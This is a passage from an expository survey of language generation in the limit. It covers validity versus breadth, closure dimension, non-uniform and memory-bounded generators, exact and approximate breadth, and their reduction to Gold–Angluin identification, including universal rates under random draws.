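Suppose that in the powers-of-two example a modified algorithm kept drawing from the set of all positive integers after seeing 1, …, s. This would be right if K were that set, but the same examples also fit Mₛ. If K were Mₛ, the algorithm would output s + 1 and other invalid numbers, and no example from Mₛ would contradict the larger language. To be valid in both cases, the algorithm has to switch to Mₛ if the examples stay inside it for long enough. If K is the set of all positive integers, the adversary can wait for that switch, show s + 1, and repeat the process with a larger s.

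As Kleinberg and Wei describe it, the algorithm can never determine whether its current language is a subset of K, so it keeps moving to smaller languages. They note that in many basic cases its current language is K at only finitely many steps; in the powers-of-two example, this happens only at step 1. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) traces the whole question of breadth to arbitrarily long descending chains of candidates, which force the algorithm to keep moving to smaller languages to avoid ones that are too large.

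Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to how people pick up the speech of a new community. Newcomers first say things no member would say, then match local usage, and later use an ever narrower range of expressions. The comparison is loose because newcomers can learn from other people's reactions that a phrase sounded wrong, while the generator gets no feedback on its outputs.

Slowing the retreat on a fixed schedule does not restore breadth. Cai and colleagues point out that if the number of candidates considered grew only logarithmically in t, or on any other fixed schedule that increases without bound, a similar example would still reduce the algorithm's share of K to zero. The timing has to depend on what happens during the run, and algorithms that retreat in this way can guarantee a fixed positive share of K.

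## How many examples valid generation needs

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem puts no limit on how many examples a generator may need before it stops producing invalid outputs. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) distinguishes three guarantees by what this number may depend on. It counts distinct examples instead of steps because an adversary can repeat one string indefinitely.

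- **Generation in the limit:** the waiting time may depend on K and on the order of the examples.
- **Non-uniform generation:** for each K there is a number d(K) such that every output is valid once d(K) distinct strings of K have appeared, in any order.
- **Uniform generation:** a single number d works for every K in the collection.

A uniform generator is also non-uniform, and a non-uniform generator also generates in the limit. Under the definitions of Li and colleagues, uniform and non-uniform generators must succeed even on streams that don't contain all of K. After enough examples, such a generator can therefore use its own latest output as the next example and continue forever without an error.

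### The closure of a sample

The closure of a finite sample S is the set of strings that belong to every candidate containing S, and therefore to K. The closure dimension of a collection is the size of the largest sample with a finite closure, where the sample must come from some candidate. It is zero if every non-empty sample has an infinite closure, and infinite if arbitrarily large samples have finite closures.

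Li and colleagues proved that uniform generation is possible exactly when the closure dimension is finite. If the dimension is d, then any d + 1 distinct examples have an infinite closure, so the generator can output an unseen string from it.

Suppose instead that for every d, some sample of at least d strings has a finite closure F. The adversary shows all of F. If the generator outputs a string in F, it has repeated an example. If it outputs a string x outside F, some candidate contains F but not x, and K could be that candidate. Either way, the generator makes an error after at least d distinct examples.

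The same argument shows that d + 1 examples are necessary when the dimension is d. The closure F of a largest sample is itself a sample with closure F, so F has at most d strings. The adversary can therefore force an error after exactly d examples.

In the threshold family, the closure of a sample with smallest element m is Lₘ. Since Lₘ is infinite, the closure dimension is zero and one example is enough.

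Some collections need more examples. Let O be the set of odd positive integers, and let Eₘ consist of all even positive integers and the first m odd ones. In the collection {O, E₃}, the sample {1, 3, 5} fits both languages, which share no other elements. Any even output would be wrong if K = O, and any unseen odd output would be wrong if K = E₃. A fourth distinct example reveals which language is K. In general, the closure dimension of {O, Eₘ} is m, and a generator needs m + 1 examples.

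The collection of O and all of E₁, E₂, E₃, … has infinite closure dimension, so no uniform bound exists. For every m, the first m odd numbers belong to O and to every Eⱼ with j at least m, and their closure contains only those m numbers.

A non-uniform generator still exists. It outputs an unseen odd number while every example is odd, and an unseen even number once an even example has appeared. Its outputs are valid from the start if K = O, and after m + 1 distinct examples if K = Eₘ, because at least one of those examples must be even.

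### Every countable collection has a non-uniform generator

The number of examples that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm needs before its outputs are always valid can depend on the order in which the adversary shows them. Let L₁ consist of the positive even numbers and all negative integers, let L₂ = K be the positive integers, and list the integers as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, …. As long as the adversary shows only even numbers, L₁ fits the examples, and K is not critical because it is not a subset of L₁. The algorithm therefore outputs −1, which is not in K, at every step. The adversary can show any number of even numbers before the first odd one, so these invalid outputs can continue for arbitrarily many steps.

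Charikar and Pabbaraju avoid this problem by combining candidates instead of choosing one. At step t, their algorithm goes through L₁, …, L_t in order and keeps a set I, initially the set of all strings.

1. If Lᵢ does not contain all the examples, skip it.
2. If Lᵢ contains all the examples and has infinitely many strings in common with I, replace I by I ∩ Lᵢ.
3. If Lᵢ contains all the examples but has only finitely many strings in common with I, skip it.
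4. After the last candidate, output any unseen string in I.

In the example above, I becomes the set of positive even numbers at step 2, and every output from then on is valid.

The number of examples needed depends on groups of candidates that have only finitely many strings in common. Let K = L_z, and let m be the size of the largest finite intersection of L_z with one or more languages before it on the list, or zero if there is none. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that the algorithm is correct once it has seen max(z, m + 1) distinct examples. By then the algorithm considers K. If the intersection of I and K were finite, it would still contain all the examples, and so at least m + 1 strings. This contradicts the definition of m, so the algorithm intersects I with K. Later intersections can only shrink I and always leave it infinite, so the output comes from K.

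Li and colleagues independently proved the same theorem from a more general result that also covers uncountable collections. A collection has a non-uniform generator exactly when it is the union of an increasing sequence of collections, each with finite closure dimension. For a countable collection L₁, L₂, L₃, …, the sequence can be {L₁}, {L₁, L₂}, {L₁, L₂, L₃} and so on. A finite collection has finite closure dimension because its languages have only finitely many intersections.

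### Membership queries are not enough

Step 2 of the algorithm requires knowing whether an intersection is infinite, which no finite number of membership queries can determine. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that no deterministic algorithm that uses only membership queries can non-uniformly generate from every collection of two languages.

Their proof builds two languages, L₀ and L₁, around a given algorithm.

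1. In each phase, put a new string in both languages and show it to the algorithm.
2. When the algorithm asks whether some string belongs to L₀ or L₁, answer consistently with earlier decisions. If the string is new, put it in exactly one of the languages, alternating between them.
3. When the algorithm outputs a string that does not yet belong to either language, put it in exactly one of them in the same way.

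Suppose the algorithm had waiting times d₀ for L₀ and d₁ for L₁, and let n be the larger. After n phases, all n examples belong to both languages, but the algorithm's latest output is either a repeat or belongs to only one of them. The adversary can take the other language as K, so the output is wrong after n distinct examples. If the algorithm asks questions forever in some phase, both languages still become infinite, and the algorithm fails because it never produces an output.

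This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result that a generator can use membership queries to generate uniformly from a finite collection, because their algorithm also receives the size of the largest finite intersection. The algorithm uses this number to determine how long to wait before searching for a common string, so that the search is certain to end. Their general theorem isn't contradicted either, since generation in the limit allows the waiting time to depend on the order of the examples.

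### Trading one language's waiting time for another's

A collection with no uniform bound can have many non-uniform generators, possibly none of them best for every language. In the earlier collection of O and all the Eₘ, for example, a generator that has seen only odd examples can guess that the language is O and output odd numbers, or guess that it is some Eₘ and output even numbers. The table gives the number of distinct examples that each of two rules needs.

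| Rule while all examples are odd | O | E₁ | E₂ | E₃ | E₄ | E₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output odd numbers from the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Output even numbers until four odd examples have appeared, then odd numbers | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

A set of waiting times is Pareto-optimal if no generator can shorten the wait for one language without lengthening it for another. Both rows are Pareto-optimal. For example, a generator that is right on O after four examples must output an odd number when it has seen 1, 3, 5 and 7, and this output is wrong if K = E₄.

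A bad list order can make some of the intersection algorithm's waiting times needlessly long. In *Pareto-optimal Non-uniform Language Generation* (2026), Charikar and Pabbaraju let the algorithm rearrange the list as it runs. As Li and Zhang describe the procedure, each language gets a score, which is the size m defined above for its place on the list. A new language starts at the end and moves forward past an earlier language only if this cannot raise the earlier language's waiting time above what its score already allows.

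Suppose the list starts E₃, O, E₁. The score of O is 3, because O and E₃ share three numbers. E₁ shares only one number with O, so it can move ahead of O without making O wait longer. It can also move ahead of E₃, since the two share infinitely many numbers. E₁ now has score 0. When E₂ arrives, it moves ahead in the same way, but E₄ stays behind O because it shares four numbers with O. The second row of the table lists these scores plus one. A language's actual waiting time may be longer if the algorithm has not yet added it to the list.

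### What a computer has checked

Li and Zhang found a gap in the published proof for this algorithm while adding it to GenLimitLib, their library of machine-checked proofs. When the algorithm gives a language a score, it also stores a group of languages whose intersection size equals that score. According to the proof, the stored group always remains a largest one as the list grows.

Two disjoint infinite languages, A and B, are a counterexample. When A is alone on the list, no group has a finite intersection, so the procedure stores an empty group and a score of 0. B then moves ahead of A, since A and B have no strings in common and 0 is no larger than A's score. The intersection of the group {A, B} is empty, and therefore finite, but the stored group is still empty, so it doesn't contain A.

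The repair replaces this claim with a weaker one. If a group made up of a language and some of the languages before it has a finite intersection, that language's score is always at least the size of the intersection. If the group doesn't include the newly inserted language, the bound held before the insertion. If it does, the procedure checked the bound before letting the new language move ahead. The weaker claim is enough for the rest of the proof, so the algorithm and its waiting times stay the same. Lean has checked the counterexample and the repaired proof.

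GenLimitLib addresses 405 claims from 30 papers. Li and Zhang report that it fully covers 217 of them and partly covers another 82. They list 14 claims as inconsistent or contradicted in their current form, and five more as having a proof gap or an unclear statement. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that this statement matches the paper. The library often omits computation, probability and running time.

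Li and Zhang also used the library to study the tradeoff between mistakes and waiting time. In one of their families, Lᵢ contains common strings c₁, …, cᵢ and an infinite set Rᵢ of strings found only in Lᵢ. After seeing exactly c₁, …, c_k, a generator can output a string from R_k or the next common string, c_{k+1}. If it always chooses from R_k, it makes up to i − 1 mistakes on Lᵢ but needs only i examples. If it always chooses c_{k+1}, it makes at most one mistake but may need i + 1 examples.

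### Collections too large to list

Grammars and computer programs are finite texts, so the languages they define form a countable collection. The collection of all infinite sets of strings is uncountable, and no generator works for all of it. But some uncountable collections are easy to generate from. For example, the collection of all sets of integers that contain every negative integer has closure dimension zero, because a generator can always output an unseen negative integer.

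Li and colleagues proved that a union of finitely many collections with finite closure dimension can be generated in the limit. This can fail if one of the collections is only non-uniformly generatable. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* reports that Hanneke and colleagues (2025) and Bai and colleagues (2026) gave a uniformly generatable collection and a non-uniformly generatable one whose union cannot be generated in the limit.

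Two collections of sets of integers show how this can happen. Let 𝒜 be the collection of all sets that contain every negative integer. Let ℬ be the countable collection of all sets that consist of finitely many integers together with every integer from some i upward. Suppose a generator works for both.

1. The adversary shows 1, 2, 3, … until the generator outputs an unseen positive integer. This must happen because {1, 2, 3, …} belongs to ℬ. The adversary never shows this integer.
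2. It shows −1, then continues upward until the generator outputs another unseen positive integer that it has not already decided to leave out. This must also happen, since continuing forever would enumerate a set in ℬ whose only unseen elements are positive. The adversary leaves out this integer too.
3. It repeats the process with −2, −3 and so on.

The finished stream enumerates a set that contains every negative integer and therefore belongs to 𝒜. The generator fails because it has output infinitely many positive integers outside this set.

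*Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, from September 2026, determines which collections have a generator. Its condition assigns each language L a finite subset T(L), called its witness. L is active on a sample S if S contains T(L) and L contains S. Generation in the limit is possible exactly when witnesses can be chosen so that, for every finite sample with at least one active language, all the languages active on it have infinitely many strings in common.

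If such an assignment exists, the generator outputs an unseen string common to all active languages. After T(K) has appeared, K is always active, so the output is valid.

For the converse, the paper converts any successful generator into one that depends only on the set of examples, not their order or repetitions. Each L then has a witness T(L) such that the output is valid for L on every finite sample that contains T(L) and lies inside L. Suppose the languages active on S had only a finite set C in common, and the generator received C as its sample. C contains S and therefore the witnesses of all the active languages, so the output must be an unseen string in every one of them. This is a contradiction, because C already contains every string they have in common.

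For a countable list, each witness can be a single string. The witness for Lᵢ can be any string in Lᵢ that is not the witness of an earlier language and does not belong to any finite set formed by intersecting Lᵢ with earlier languages. These conditions exclude only finitely many strings, so a witness always exists. If the active languages on some sample had a finite intersection, it would contain the witness of the last active language on the list, which contradicts how that witness was chosen.

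A witness is a weaker requirement than a tell-tale because it allows several languages to remain possible forever, as long as they have enough strings in common. The paper also shows that some uncountable collections need arbitrarily large witnesses. The characterization has been checked in Lean, but it does not provide a procedure for finding the witnesses.

### Random examples

In the random-draw version of the game, an adversary can no longer withhold a string. A string may still take a long time to appear, but the chance that it hasn't appeared shrinks as the sample grows.

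Kalavasis and colleagues measure this with universal rates. A rate is a function R(n) that tends to zero. An algorithm achieves the rate R if, for every K in the collection and every distribution P that this version allows for K, there are positive constants C and c such that

error after n draws ≤ C · R(cn) for every n.

The function R must be the same for every distribution P, but C and c can depend on P. The rate is exponential if R(n) = e⁻ⁿ.

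Kalavasis and colleagues prove that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's unmodified algorithm achieves an exponential rate on every countable collection. Let K be L_z. For each earlier candidate that lacks some string of K, choose one such string, and let p be the smallest probability among the chosen strings. After n draws, the chance that a particular chosen string has not appeared is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. There are at most z − 1 chosen strings, so the chance that at least one is missing is at most (z − 1)e⁻ᵖⁿ. Once all the chosen strings have appeared and n is at least z, K is critical, so the output is valid.

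The constants can make this guarantee weak in practice. In the earlier example, K is the positive integers and the algorithm outputs −1 until it sees an odd number. If odd numbers have a total probability of one in a million, the algorithm still has a 37 percent chance of being wrong after a million draws and about a 0.005 percent chance after ten million.

No algorithm can achieve a rate faster than exponential on a collection where every generator needs at least two distinct examples. This is because all n draws are the same string with probability qⁿ, for some positive q, and one string may not be enough information.

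For identification, Kalavasis and colleagues use a more general method to turn a guarantee in the limit into a rate. They split the n draws into batches, run the learner on each, and take a majority vote. If each batch is large enough to give the right answer with probability two thirds, the chance that most of k batches are wrong is at most e^(−k/18). The learner doesn't know how large a batch must be, so the batch size has to grow slowly with n. The number of batches then grows slightly more slowly than n, which makes the rate almost exponential. Since K may appear on the list more than once, a vote for a language counts for every copy of it.

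Voting doesn't work the same way for generation, because most batches may output different valid strings while a few agree on an invalid one. Letting each output vote for every language that contains it doesn't help either, because a candidate containing all strings would get every vote. Kalavasis and colleagues left open whether there is a general way to convert any generator that works in the limit into one with an exponential rate. Rates for generation with breadth are a separate problem, tied to identification.

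### Generating with limited memory

All the generators discussed so far can use every example they have seen. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, study generators that retain only some of them, or none.

A memoryless generator receives only the current example. If it outputs single strings, the adversary can make it repeat an earlier example. If the generator outputs y when given x, the adversary shows y and then x, and the generator outputs y even though it is no longer new. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore let the generator output an infinite set, which succeeds if it lies inside K, even if it includes some earlier examples.

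The adversary can also defeat some memoryless generators by repeating one example infinitely often. In the collection {O, E₃}, no infinite set is valid for both languages when the example is 1, so a memoryless generator must fail on one of them if 1 appears infinitely often. Kleinberg and colleagues show that every countable collection has a memoryless generator if each string appears only finitely often. Without this restriction, one exists exactly when a generator with full memory could succeed on every language after any single example, as in the threshold family.

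A memoryless generator can use the intersection algorithm of Charikar and Pabbaraju. It fixes a numbering of the strings, and when string number n appears, it runs the algorithm on that string alone with the first n candidates. The resulting set lies inside K if K is among those candidates and the string does not belong to a finite intersection of K with earlier candidates. Only finitely many strings of K fail either condition, and each appears finitely often, so the generator eventually stops making errors.

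Limited memory has a larger effect on coverage. With infinitely many candidates, Kleinberg and colleagues show that a generator with bounded memory cannot guarantee that it covers any positive share of K. With k candidates, a memoryless generator can guarantee that infinitely many of its output sets cover at least a 1/μ(k − 1) share of K, where μ(j) is the binomial coefficient "j choose ⌊j/2⌋". For some collections, this is the best possible share.

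With five candidates, the guaranteed share of K is one sixth. Remembering the last million examples does not improve this guarantee, because the adversary can separate any two informative examples by more than a million uninformative ones. If the generator can choose which examples to keep, keeping one raises the guarantee to one third, keeping two raises it to one half, and keeping three is enough to cover essentially all of K.

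Identification is harder still with limited memory. Let T be an infinite set and a, b and c three other strings, and take the languages T ∪ {a, b}, T ∪ {a, c} and T ∪ {b, c}. Suppose a learner remembers only its latest guess and identifies all three. Once it has settled on the correct language, no repeated example may change its guess, so if it has guessed T ∪ {a, b}, it must keep that guess when it sees a, b or any string of T.

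Suppose the learner guesses T ∪ {a, b} after a first example from T. The adversary then shows either a or b, which leaves the guess unchanged, followed by c and the rest of T. From c onward, the learner makes the same guesses in both cases, although K is T ∪ {a, c} if the adversary showed a and T ∪ {b, c} if it showed b. If the first guess is a different language, the same argument works with the letters swapped.

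Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a learner with this little memory can still succeed on every finite collection if its final guess is allowed to differ from K in finitely many strings.

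## Covering every valid string: impossible unless the language can be identified

A generator that is eventually valid may still leave out most of K. The strictest remedy is to require it to produce every string of K and nothing else. This is as hard as identification, even though a generator could produce every string of K without knowing where K is on the list of candidates. A generator can meet the requirement only if the collection is one that a learner could identify.

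### Exact breadth

A generator that outputs sets has exact breadth in the limit if, for every K in the collection and every enumeration of K, its output set Gₙ equals K ∖ Sₙ at every step n from some step n* onward. If K = L₃ in the threshold family and the examples so far are 3, 5 and 7, the only acceptable output is {4, 6, 8, 9, 10, …}.

In the random-draw version, the output set is the support of the generator's distribution, and the error after n draws is

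Pr[ supp(Gₙ) ≠ K ∖ S ].

A generator errs if it can output an invalid string, if there is an unseen valid string it cannot output, or if it can repeat an example. It has exact breadth if its probability of erring tends to zero as the number of examples grows, for every language K and every distribution of examples that gives positive probability to exactly the strings of K.

The ban on repeating training examples matters much less here than it does for validity alone. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that a generator that covers K ∖ S will cover K if it outputs a random training example half of the time. A generator that covers K can be converted to cover K ∖ S by discarding any output that repeats an example and drawing again.

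Allowing repeats gives a simple link to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let P be the distribution of the examples and G the generator's distribution. Mode collapse makes KL(P‖G) infinite and hallucination makes KL(G‖P) infinite, so if both divergences are finite, the generator's support is exactly K.

A generator can have exact breadth without both divergences being finite. Suppose that the nth string of K has probability proportional to 1/n² under P and to 2⁻ⁿ under G. Both distributions can produce every string of K, but the terms of KL(P‖G) shrink only about as fast as 1/n, so their sum is infinite. Exact breadth is therefore a weaker requirement than two finite divergences, and a proof that it is impossible also rules out the stronger requirement.

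### How breadth would reveal the language

To use a generator with exact breadth for identification, a learner needs information from it that the examples do not already provide. The generator's outputs are not enough, because they are only more strings from K. In 1988, Angluin showed that even random draws from K do not make an unidentifiable collection identifiable, and according to Kalavasis and colleagues, this holds even if the distribution is computable.

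If a generator achieves exact breadth, any string that is neither an example nor a possible output must lie outside K. This is useful because it cannot be learned from any stream of valid examples alone.

Kalavasis and colleagues' argument rests on three premises:

1. From some step n* on, Gₙ = K ∖ Sₙ.
2. For every n, some procedure can decide whether any given string belongs to Gₙ.
3. The learner can make membership queries about the candidates, as usual.

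The learner fixes a numbering x₁, x₂, x₃, … of all strings. At step n it marks each of x₁, …, xₙ as valid if it is an example or belongs to Gₙ, and as invalid otherwise. It then names the first of L₁, …, Lₙ that agrees with all n marks, or an arbitrary candidate if none does.

From step n* on, every mark is correct, so the learner has correct labels for both valid and invalid strings, as it would from Gold's informant. As with the informant, it settles on K because each wrong candidate before K on the list eventually disagrees with a label. It does not need to detect when n* has passed.

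Since this works for every K and every enumeration, the learner identifies the collection. If the collection is unidentifiable, no such learner exists, so no generator that satisfies the second premise can have exact breadth.

Kalavasis and colleagues first considered a stronger premise, that the learner could ask whether the generator's whole output set lies inside a given candidate language. K would then be the last critical language that contains that set. But this question compares infinite sets, and it is unclear when anyone could answer it, while questions about single strings turn out to be enough.

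The converse is easier to prove. If a learner can identify the language, a generator can run that learner and sample from all the unseen strings of the language it names. The generator picks a random number n, giving every n a nonzero probability, and outputs xₙ if that string is unseen and belongs to the named language. Otherwise it picks again.

Exact breadth is therefore possible for every finite collection, and impossible for the regular languages. *Flood and Harvest* (2026), which applies the theory to the generation of valuable mathematics, describes a common pattern behind the failures, in which a chain M₁ ⊂ M₂ ⊂ M₃ ⊂ … of candidates has a union that is also a candidate. Every finite part of the union lies inside some Mᵢ, so the union has no tell-tale. In the threshold family, L₀ ⊂ L₋₁ ⊂ L₋₂ ⊂ … is such a chain, and its union is ℤ.

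### The failure on the threshold family

The learner works on the threshold family as long as K is not ℤ. Suppose the generator outputs every unseen integer above the smallest example. As before, the candidates are ordered ℤ, L₀, L₁, L₋₁, L₂, L₋₂, L₃, … and the integers 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. If K is L₃ and the examples begin 7, 5, 12, 3, the generator outputs exactly the unseen members of K from step 4 on. At step 7 the learner marks 3 as valid and 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and −3 as invalid. This eliminates ℤ, L₀, L₁, L₋₁, L₂ and L₋₂, each of which contains 0, 1 or 2, and the learner names L₃ from then on.

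If K is ℤ, the same generator never has exact breadth. Adding a rule for recognising ℤ can make it fail on another language. For example, suppose the generator switches to outputting all unseen integers once 100 examples have each been smaller than every example before them. The adversary can choose K = L₋₁₀₀ and begin with 0, −1, −2, …, −100. The generator then switches, and its output set includes −101 and all smaller integers, which are not in K. No later example contradicts the switch, because every element of K is also in ℤ.

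Every other repair fails too, because the adversary can use the strategy from the proof of Gold's theorem. The only change is that each stage, for L₀, L₋₁, L₋₂ and so on in turn, ends when the output set is exactly the unseen part of that language, instead of when a learner names it. The finished stream enumerates ℤ, yet at the end of every stage the output set omits infinitely many integers. The argument doesn't require testing what the generator can produce, which suggests that the second premise is unnecessary.

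### Testing what a generator can produce

The task in the second premise is to decide, given a generator's program and a string x, whether the program outputs x with positive probability. Kalavasis and colleagues call this the membership oracle problem.

No algorithm can decide, for every generator, whether that generator can output a given string. For any computer program, we can build a generator that flips a coin until it gets heads, then runs the program for as many steps as there were flips. It outputs "a" if the program halts in that time and "b" otherwise. The generator can output "a" exactly when the program eventually halts, so an algorithm that worked for all generators would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

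Only the negative answers are difficult to get. If a generator can produce x, trying longer and longer sequences of coin flips will eventually confirm it, but if it cannot, the search may never end. The learner above needs negative answers to eliminate candidates that are too large.

Generators that write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time avoid this problem. Suppose a model computes a probability for each possible next token. To test whether it can produce a given string of twelve tokens, one computes the probability of the first token, of the second given the first, and so on, ending with the probability that the model stops after the twelfth. The model can produce the string exactly when none of these thirteen probabilities is zero. The test also works for top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, because it sets the other probabilities to zero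 by a computable rule.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove a more general result, which allows the program that chooses each token to do any amount of computation, use random bits, keep notes, and call other models or a code interpreter, provided that it always halts. Such a program can read only a bounded number of random bits per token, since otherwise some infinite sequence of bits would keep it running forever. The test can therefore try every sequence of bits for the tokens of x and check whether any produces x. The coin-flipping generator does not meet the halting condition, because it would run forever if every flip came up tails.

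The theorem requires only that such a test exist, not that the people who train or use the generator have it. In a 2025 talk, Kalavasis and colleagues called the premise mild because it covers next-token predictors, though how closely real language models fit the rest of the theorem is a separate question. The theorem left open whether a generator with no such test could have exact breadth on an unidentifiable collection.

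### The uniqueness criterion

Charikar and Pabbaraju gave a partial answer by constructing a collection for which no generator of any kind has exact breadth. In their follow-up paper, Kalavasis and colleagues proved the same for every unidentifiable collection. Their proof uses only one property of exact breadth, which they call uniqueness.

A property satisfies the uniqueness criterion for a collection if no generator's output can have that property for two different candidate languages at once. Exact breadth satisfies this criterion because if Gₙ equals both K ∖ Sₙ and L ∖ Sₙ, and both languages contain all the examples in Sₙ, then adding Sₙ back to Gₙ gives K = L.

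A generator can achieve a unique property in the limit, for every K and every enumeration, only if every candidate has a tell-tale. To prove this, suppose some candidate L* has no tell-tale, and fix an order for its strings. The adversary proceeds as follows.

1. It shows the first string of L*. This string alone is not a tell-tale, so some candidate M₁ contains it and is a proper subset of L*.
2. It shows the strings of M₁, in the order fixed for L*, until the generator's output has the property for M₁.
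3. It goes back and shows the strings of L* that it skipped. If it skipped none, it continues through L* until it has shown a string outside M₁.
4. The examples so far are a finite subset of L*, so they are not a tell-tale either. Some candidate M₂ contains all of them and is a proper subset of L*. The adversary repeats the process with M₂, then M₃, and so on.

If some stage never ends, the stream enumerates that stage's language Mᵢ, and the generator fails for K = Mᵢ. If every stage ends, the stream enumerates L*. At the end of each stage's second step, the output has the property for Mᵢ and so, by uniqueness, lacks it for L*. The generator therefore fails infinitely often for K = L*.

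The adversary reacts only to the generator's outputs, not to how it produces them, so the result also covers generators that no computer could run.

Consider a collection of almost identical candidates: the set of all positive integers and, for each i, the set of all positive integers except i. The adversary shows 1, 3, 4, 5, … until the generator's output set is exactly the unseen part of "everything except 2". Suppose this happens at 50. The adversary then shows 2, so the examples are 1 to 50, and continues with 52, 53, 54, … until the output set is exactly the unseen part of "everything except 51". If this goes on forever, K is the set of all positive integers, and the generator's output is wrong infinitely often, each time because it omits one number.

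### Other goals that single out K

The theorem applies to any goal that at most one candidate can satisfy at a time. One such goal is unambiguous generation, which allows both hallucinations and omissions. It requires only that the output set eventually be closer to K than to any other candidate, where the distance between two sets is the number of strings that belong to exactly one of them.

For example, let K be L₃ in the threshold family, allow repeats, and suppose that the output set is {0, 3, 4, 5, …} without 10. This set contains the invalid integer 0 and lacks the valid integer 10, so its distance from L₃ is 2. Its distance from L₀, L₂ and L₄ is 3, and the other candidates are even further away. The output is therefore unambiguous for L₃. But no set can be strictly closest to two candidates, so unambiguous generation satisfies the uniqueness criterion and is impossible on every unidentifiable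 collection.

Kalavasis and colleagues draw the same conclusion about evaluation scores. A generator's hallucination rate against a language is the share of its outputs outside that language. At most one candidate can have the strictly lowest rate, so a generator can have a strictly lower rate against K than against any other candidate, for every K, only if Angluin's condition holds. The same argument applies to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and to any other score.

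Angluin's condition is necessary for these goals but may not be sufficient. Every string of L₃ is also in ℤ, so any generator's hallucination rate is at least as high against L₃ as against ℤ. The same problem arises with only two candidate languages if one contains the other, even though a learner can identify the correct language in any finite collection.

The result also does not limit how low the rate against K can be. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually has a rate of zero against K for every countable collection. Its rate is then also zero against every candidate that contains K, and possibly against some smaller candidates. No score can always end up singling out K on an unidentifiable collection.

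### Why random examples do not help

With random draws, the adversary no longer controls the order of the examples. This makes some other learning problems solvable when they otherwise wouldn't be. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of learning a threshold on the real line from labelled points. An adversary who chooses the points can force endless mistakes, but a learner given random points becomes more and more accurate.

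Exact breadth doesn't benefit in this way because the adversary still chooses the distribution. Suppose some generator's error tends to zero for every K in the threshold family and every distribution. The adversary can then build a distribution on which that generator fails, which is a contradiction.

1. Start with any distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the integers 0, 1, 2, …. For some sample size n₁, the output set is exactly the unseen part of L₀ with probability at least 75 percent.
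2. Shift a little probability to −1, taking it from the other integers in proportion, so that n₁ draws include −1 with probability at most 1 percent. The new distribution belongs to L₋₁, so for some larger sample size n₂ the output set is exactly the unseen part of L₋₁ with probability at least 75 percent.
3. Shift a much smaller amount to −2, so that n₂ draws include −2 with probability at most half a percent. Continue in the same way with −3, −4 and so on, halving the allowance each time.

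The limiting distribution gives positive probability to every integer, so K is ℤ. At each of the sample sizes n₁, n₂, n₃, …, the chance that the sample includes an integer added at that stage or later is at most 2 percent. So with probability at least 73 percent, the output set is the unseen part of some threshold language and omits almost all negative integers, which means the error does not tend to zero.

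Kalavasis and colleagues first prove that no rate of identification is possible for unidentifiable collections. For every learner, there is some language K and some distribution for which the probability of naming the wrong language does not tend to zero. Angluin had shown in 1988 that, under some distribution, the learner has at least a one-third probability of failing to settle on a correct answer. Kalavasis and colleagues strengthen this result by showing that the learner has at least the same probability of naming a wrong language infinitely often.

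This is still not enough, because a learner could be wrong infinitely often while becoming steadily more reliable. If its chance of being wrong at step n is 1/n, independently of the other steps, that chance tends to zero, but the learner makes infinitely many mistakes with probability 1. To exclude this case, the proof again uses the majority vote over batches. If the learner's error probability settled below one half, voting would make it shrink almost exponentially. The sum of the error probabilities over all n would then be finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the learner would make only finitely many mistakes with probability 1. This contradicts the one-third bound.

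The reduction then applies to breadth. Once n is large enough, the learner built from the generator can be wrong only when the generator's output set is wrong. A rate for exact breadth would therefore give the same rate for identification, up to constants, but identification has no rate when the collection is not identifiable.

This version still assumes that one can test what the generator can produce. The follow-up paper drops this assumption for random draws too, but only sketches the proof. Its method is to train a generator on each batch and keep drawing from all of them until a large enough fraction, such as more than two thirds, produce the same string. Voting fails for generators that are only valid, but generators with exact breadth can all produce any string of K, so every such string can win the vote. No invalid string can win the vote if few enough of the generators are faulty.

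For identifiable collections, exact breadth is possible at almost exponential rates. For any function g such that g(n)/n tends to zero, some generator's error after n draws is at most C · e^(−g(cn)), with constants C and c as before. For example, if g(n) = n/ln n, the bound after a million draws is about e^(−72,000), ignoring the constants, instead of the e^(−1,000,000) that an exponential rate would give.

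Kalavasis and colleagues remove this small loss for finite collections, and for all identifiable collections if the learner can ask whether one candidate language is a subset of another. Their follow-up paper states the exactly exponential rate for every identifiable collection without mentioning these subset queries. It says that the rate follows from the earlier results, but the general proof there relies on the queries.

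Under random draws, every collection either allows exact breadth at close to the fastest rate possible for valid generation alone or does not allow it at any rate.

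## Missing only finitely many strings

Under exact breadth, a generator fails if it leaves out even one valid string. For some collections, this strictness is the only obstacle. One example is the earlier collection of almost identical candidates, the one-gap family, which consists of ℕ, the set of positive integers, and the set ℕ∖{i} for each i. The adversary defeats every generator on this family by making it leave out one number at a time. Kalavasis et al. and Charikar and Pabbaraju studied weaker goals that tolerate small omissions and worked out which collections allow each one.

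### Approximate breadth

A generator has approximate breadth if, from some step on, its output set Gₙ lies inside K and misses only finitely many strings of K:

Gₙ ⊆ K and |K ∖ Gₙ| < ∞.

If K is L₃ in the threshold family, the set {10, 11, 12, …} meets this requirement because it misses only the seven integers from 3 to 9, but {3, 5, 7, …} fails because it misses every even number in K. Only finitely many examples have appeared at any step, so including or excluding them does not affect whether the output set meets the requirement.

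A generator with approximate breadth can miss any finite number of strings, and that number can grow from step to step. It could miss every English sentence of fewer than a thousand characters, because there are only finitely many of them.

### Exhaustive and unambiguous generation

Charikar and Pabbaraju's goal, exhaustive generation, concerns the endless list of strings that their algorithm would work through if the examples stopped. While examples keep coming, it outputs only the first string on its current list. The algorithm generates exhaustively if two things hold from some step on:

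1. The list contains only finitely many strings outside K.
2. Every string of K is on the list, among the examples so far, or among the strings that the algorithm output at earlier steps.

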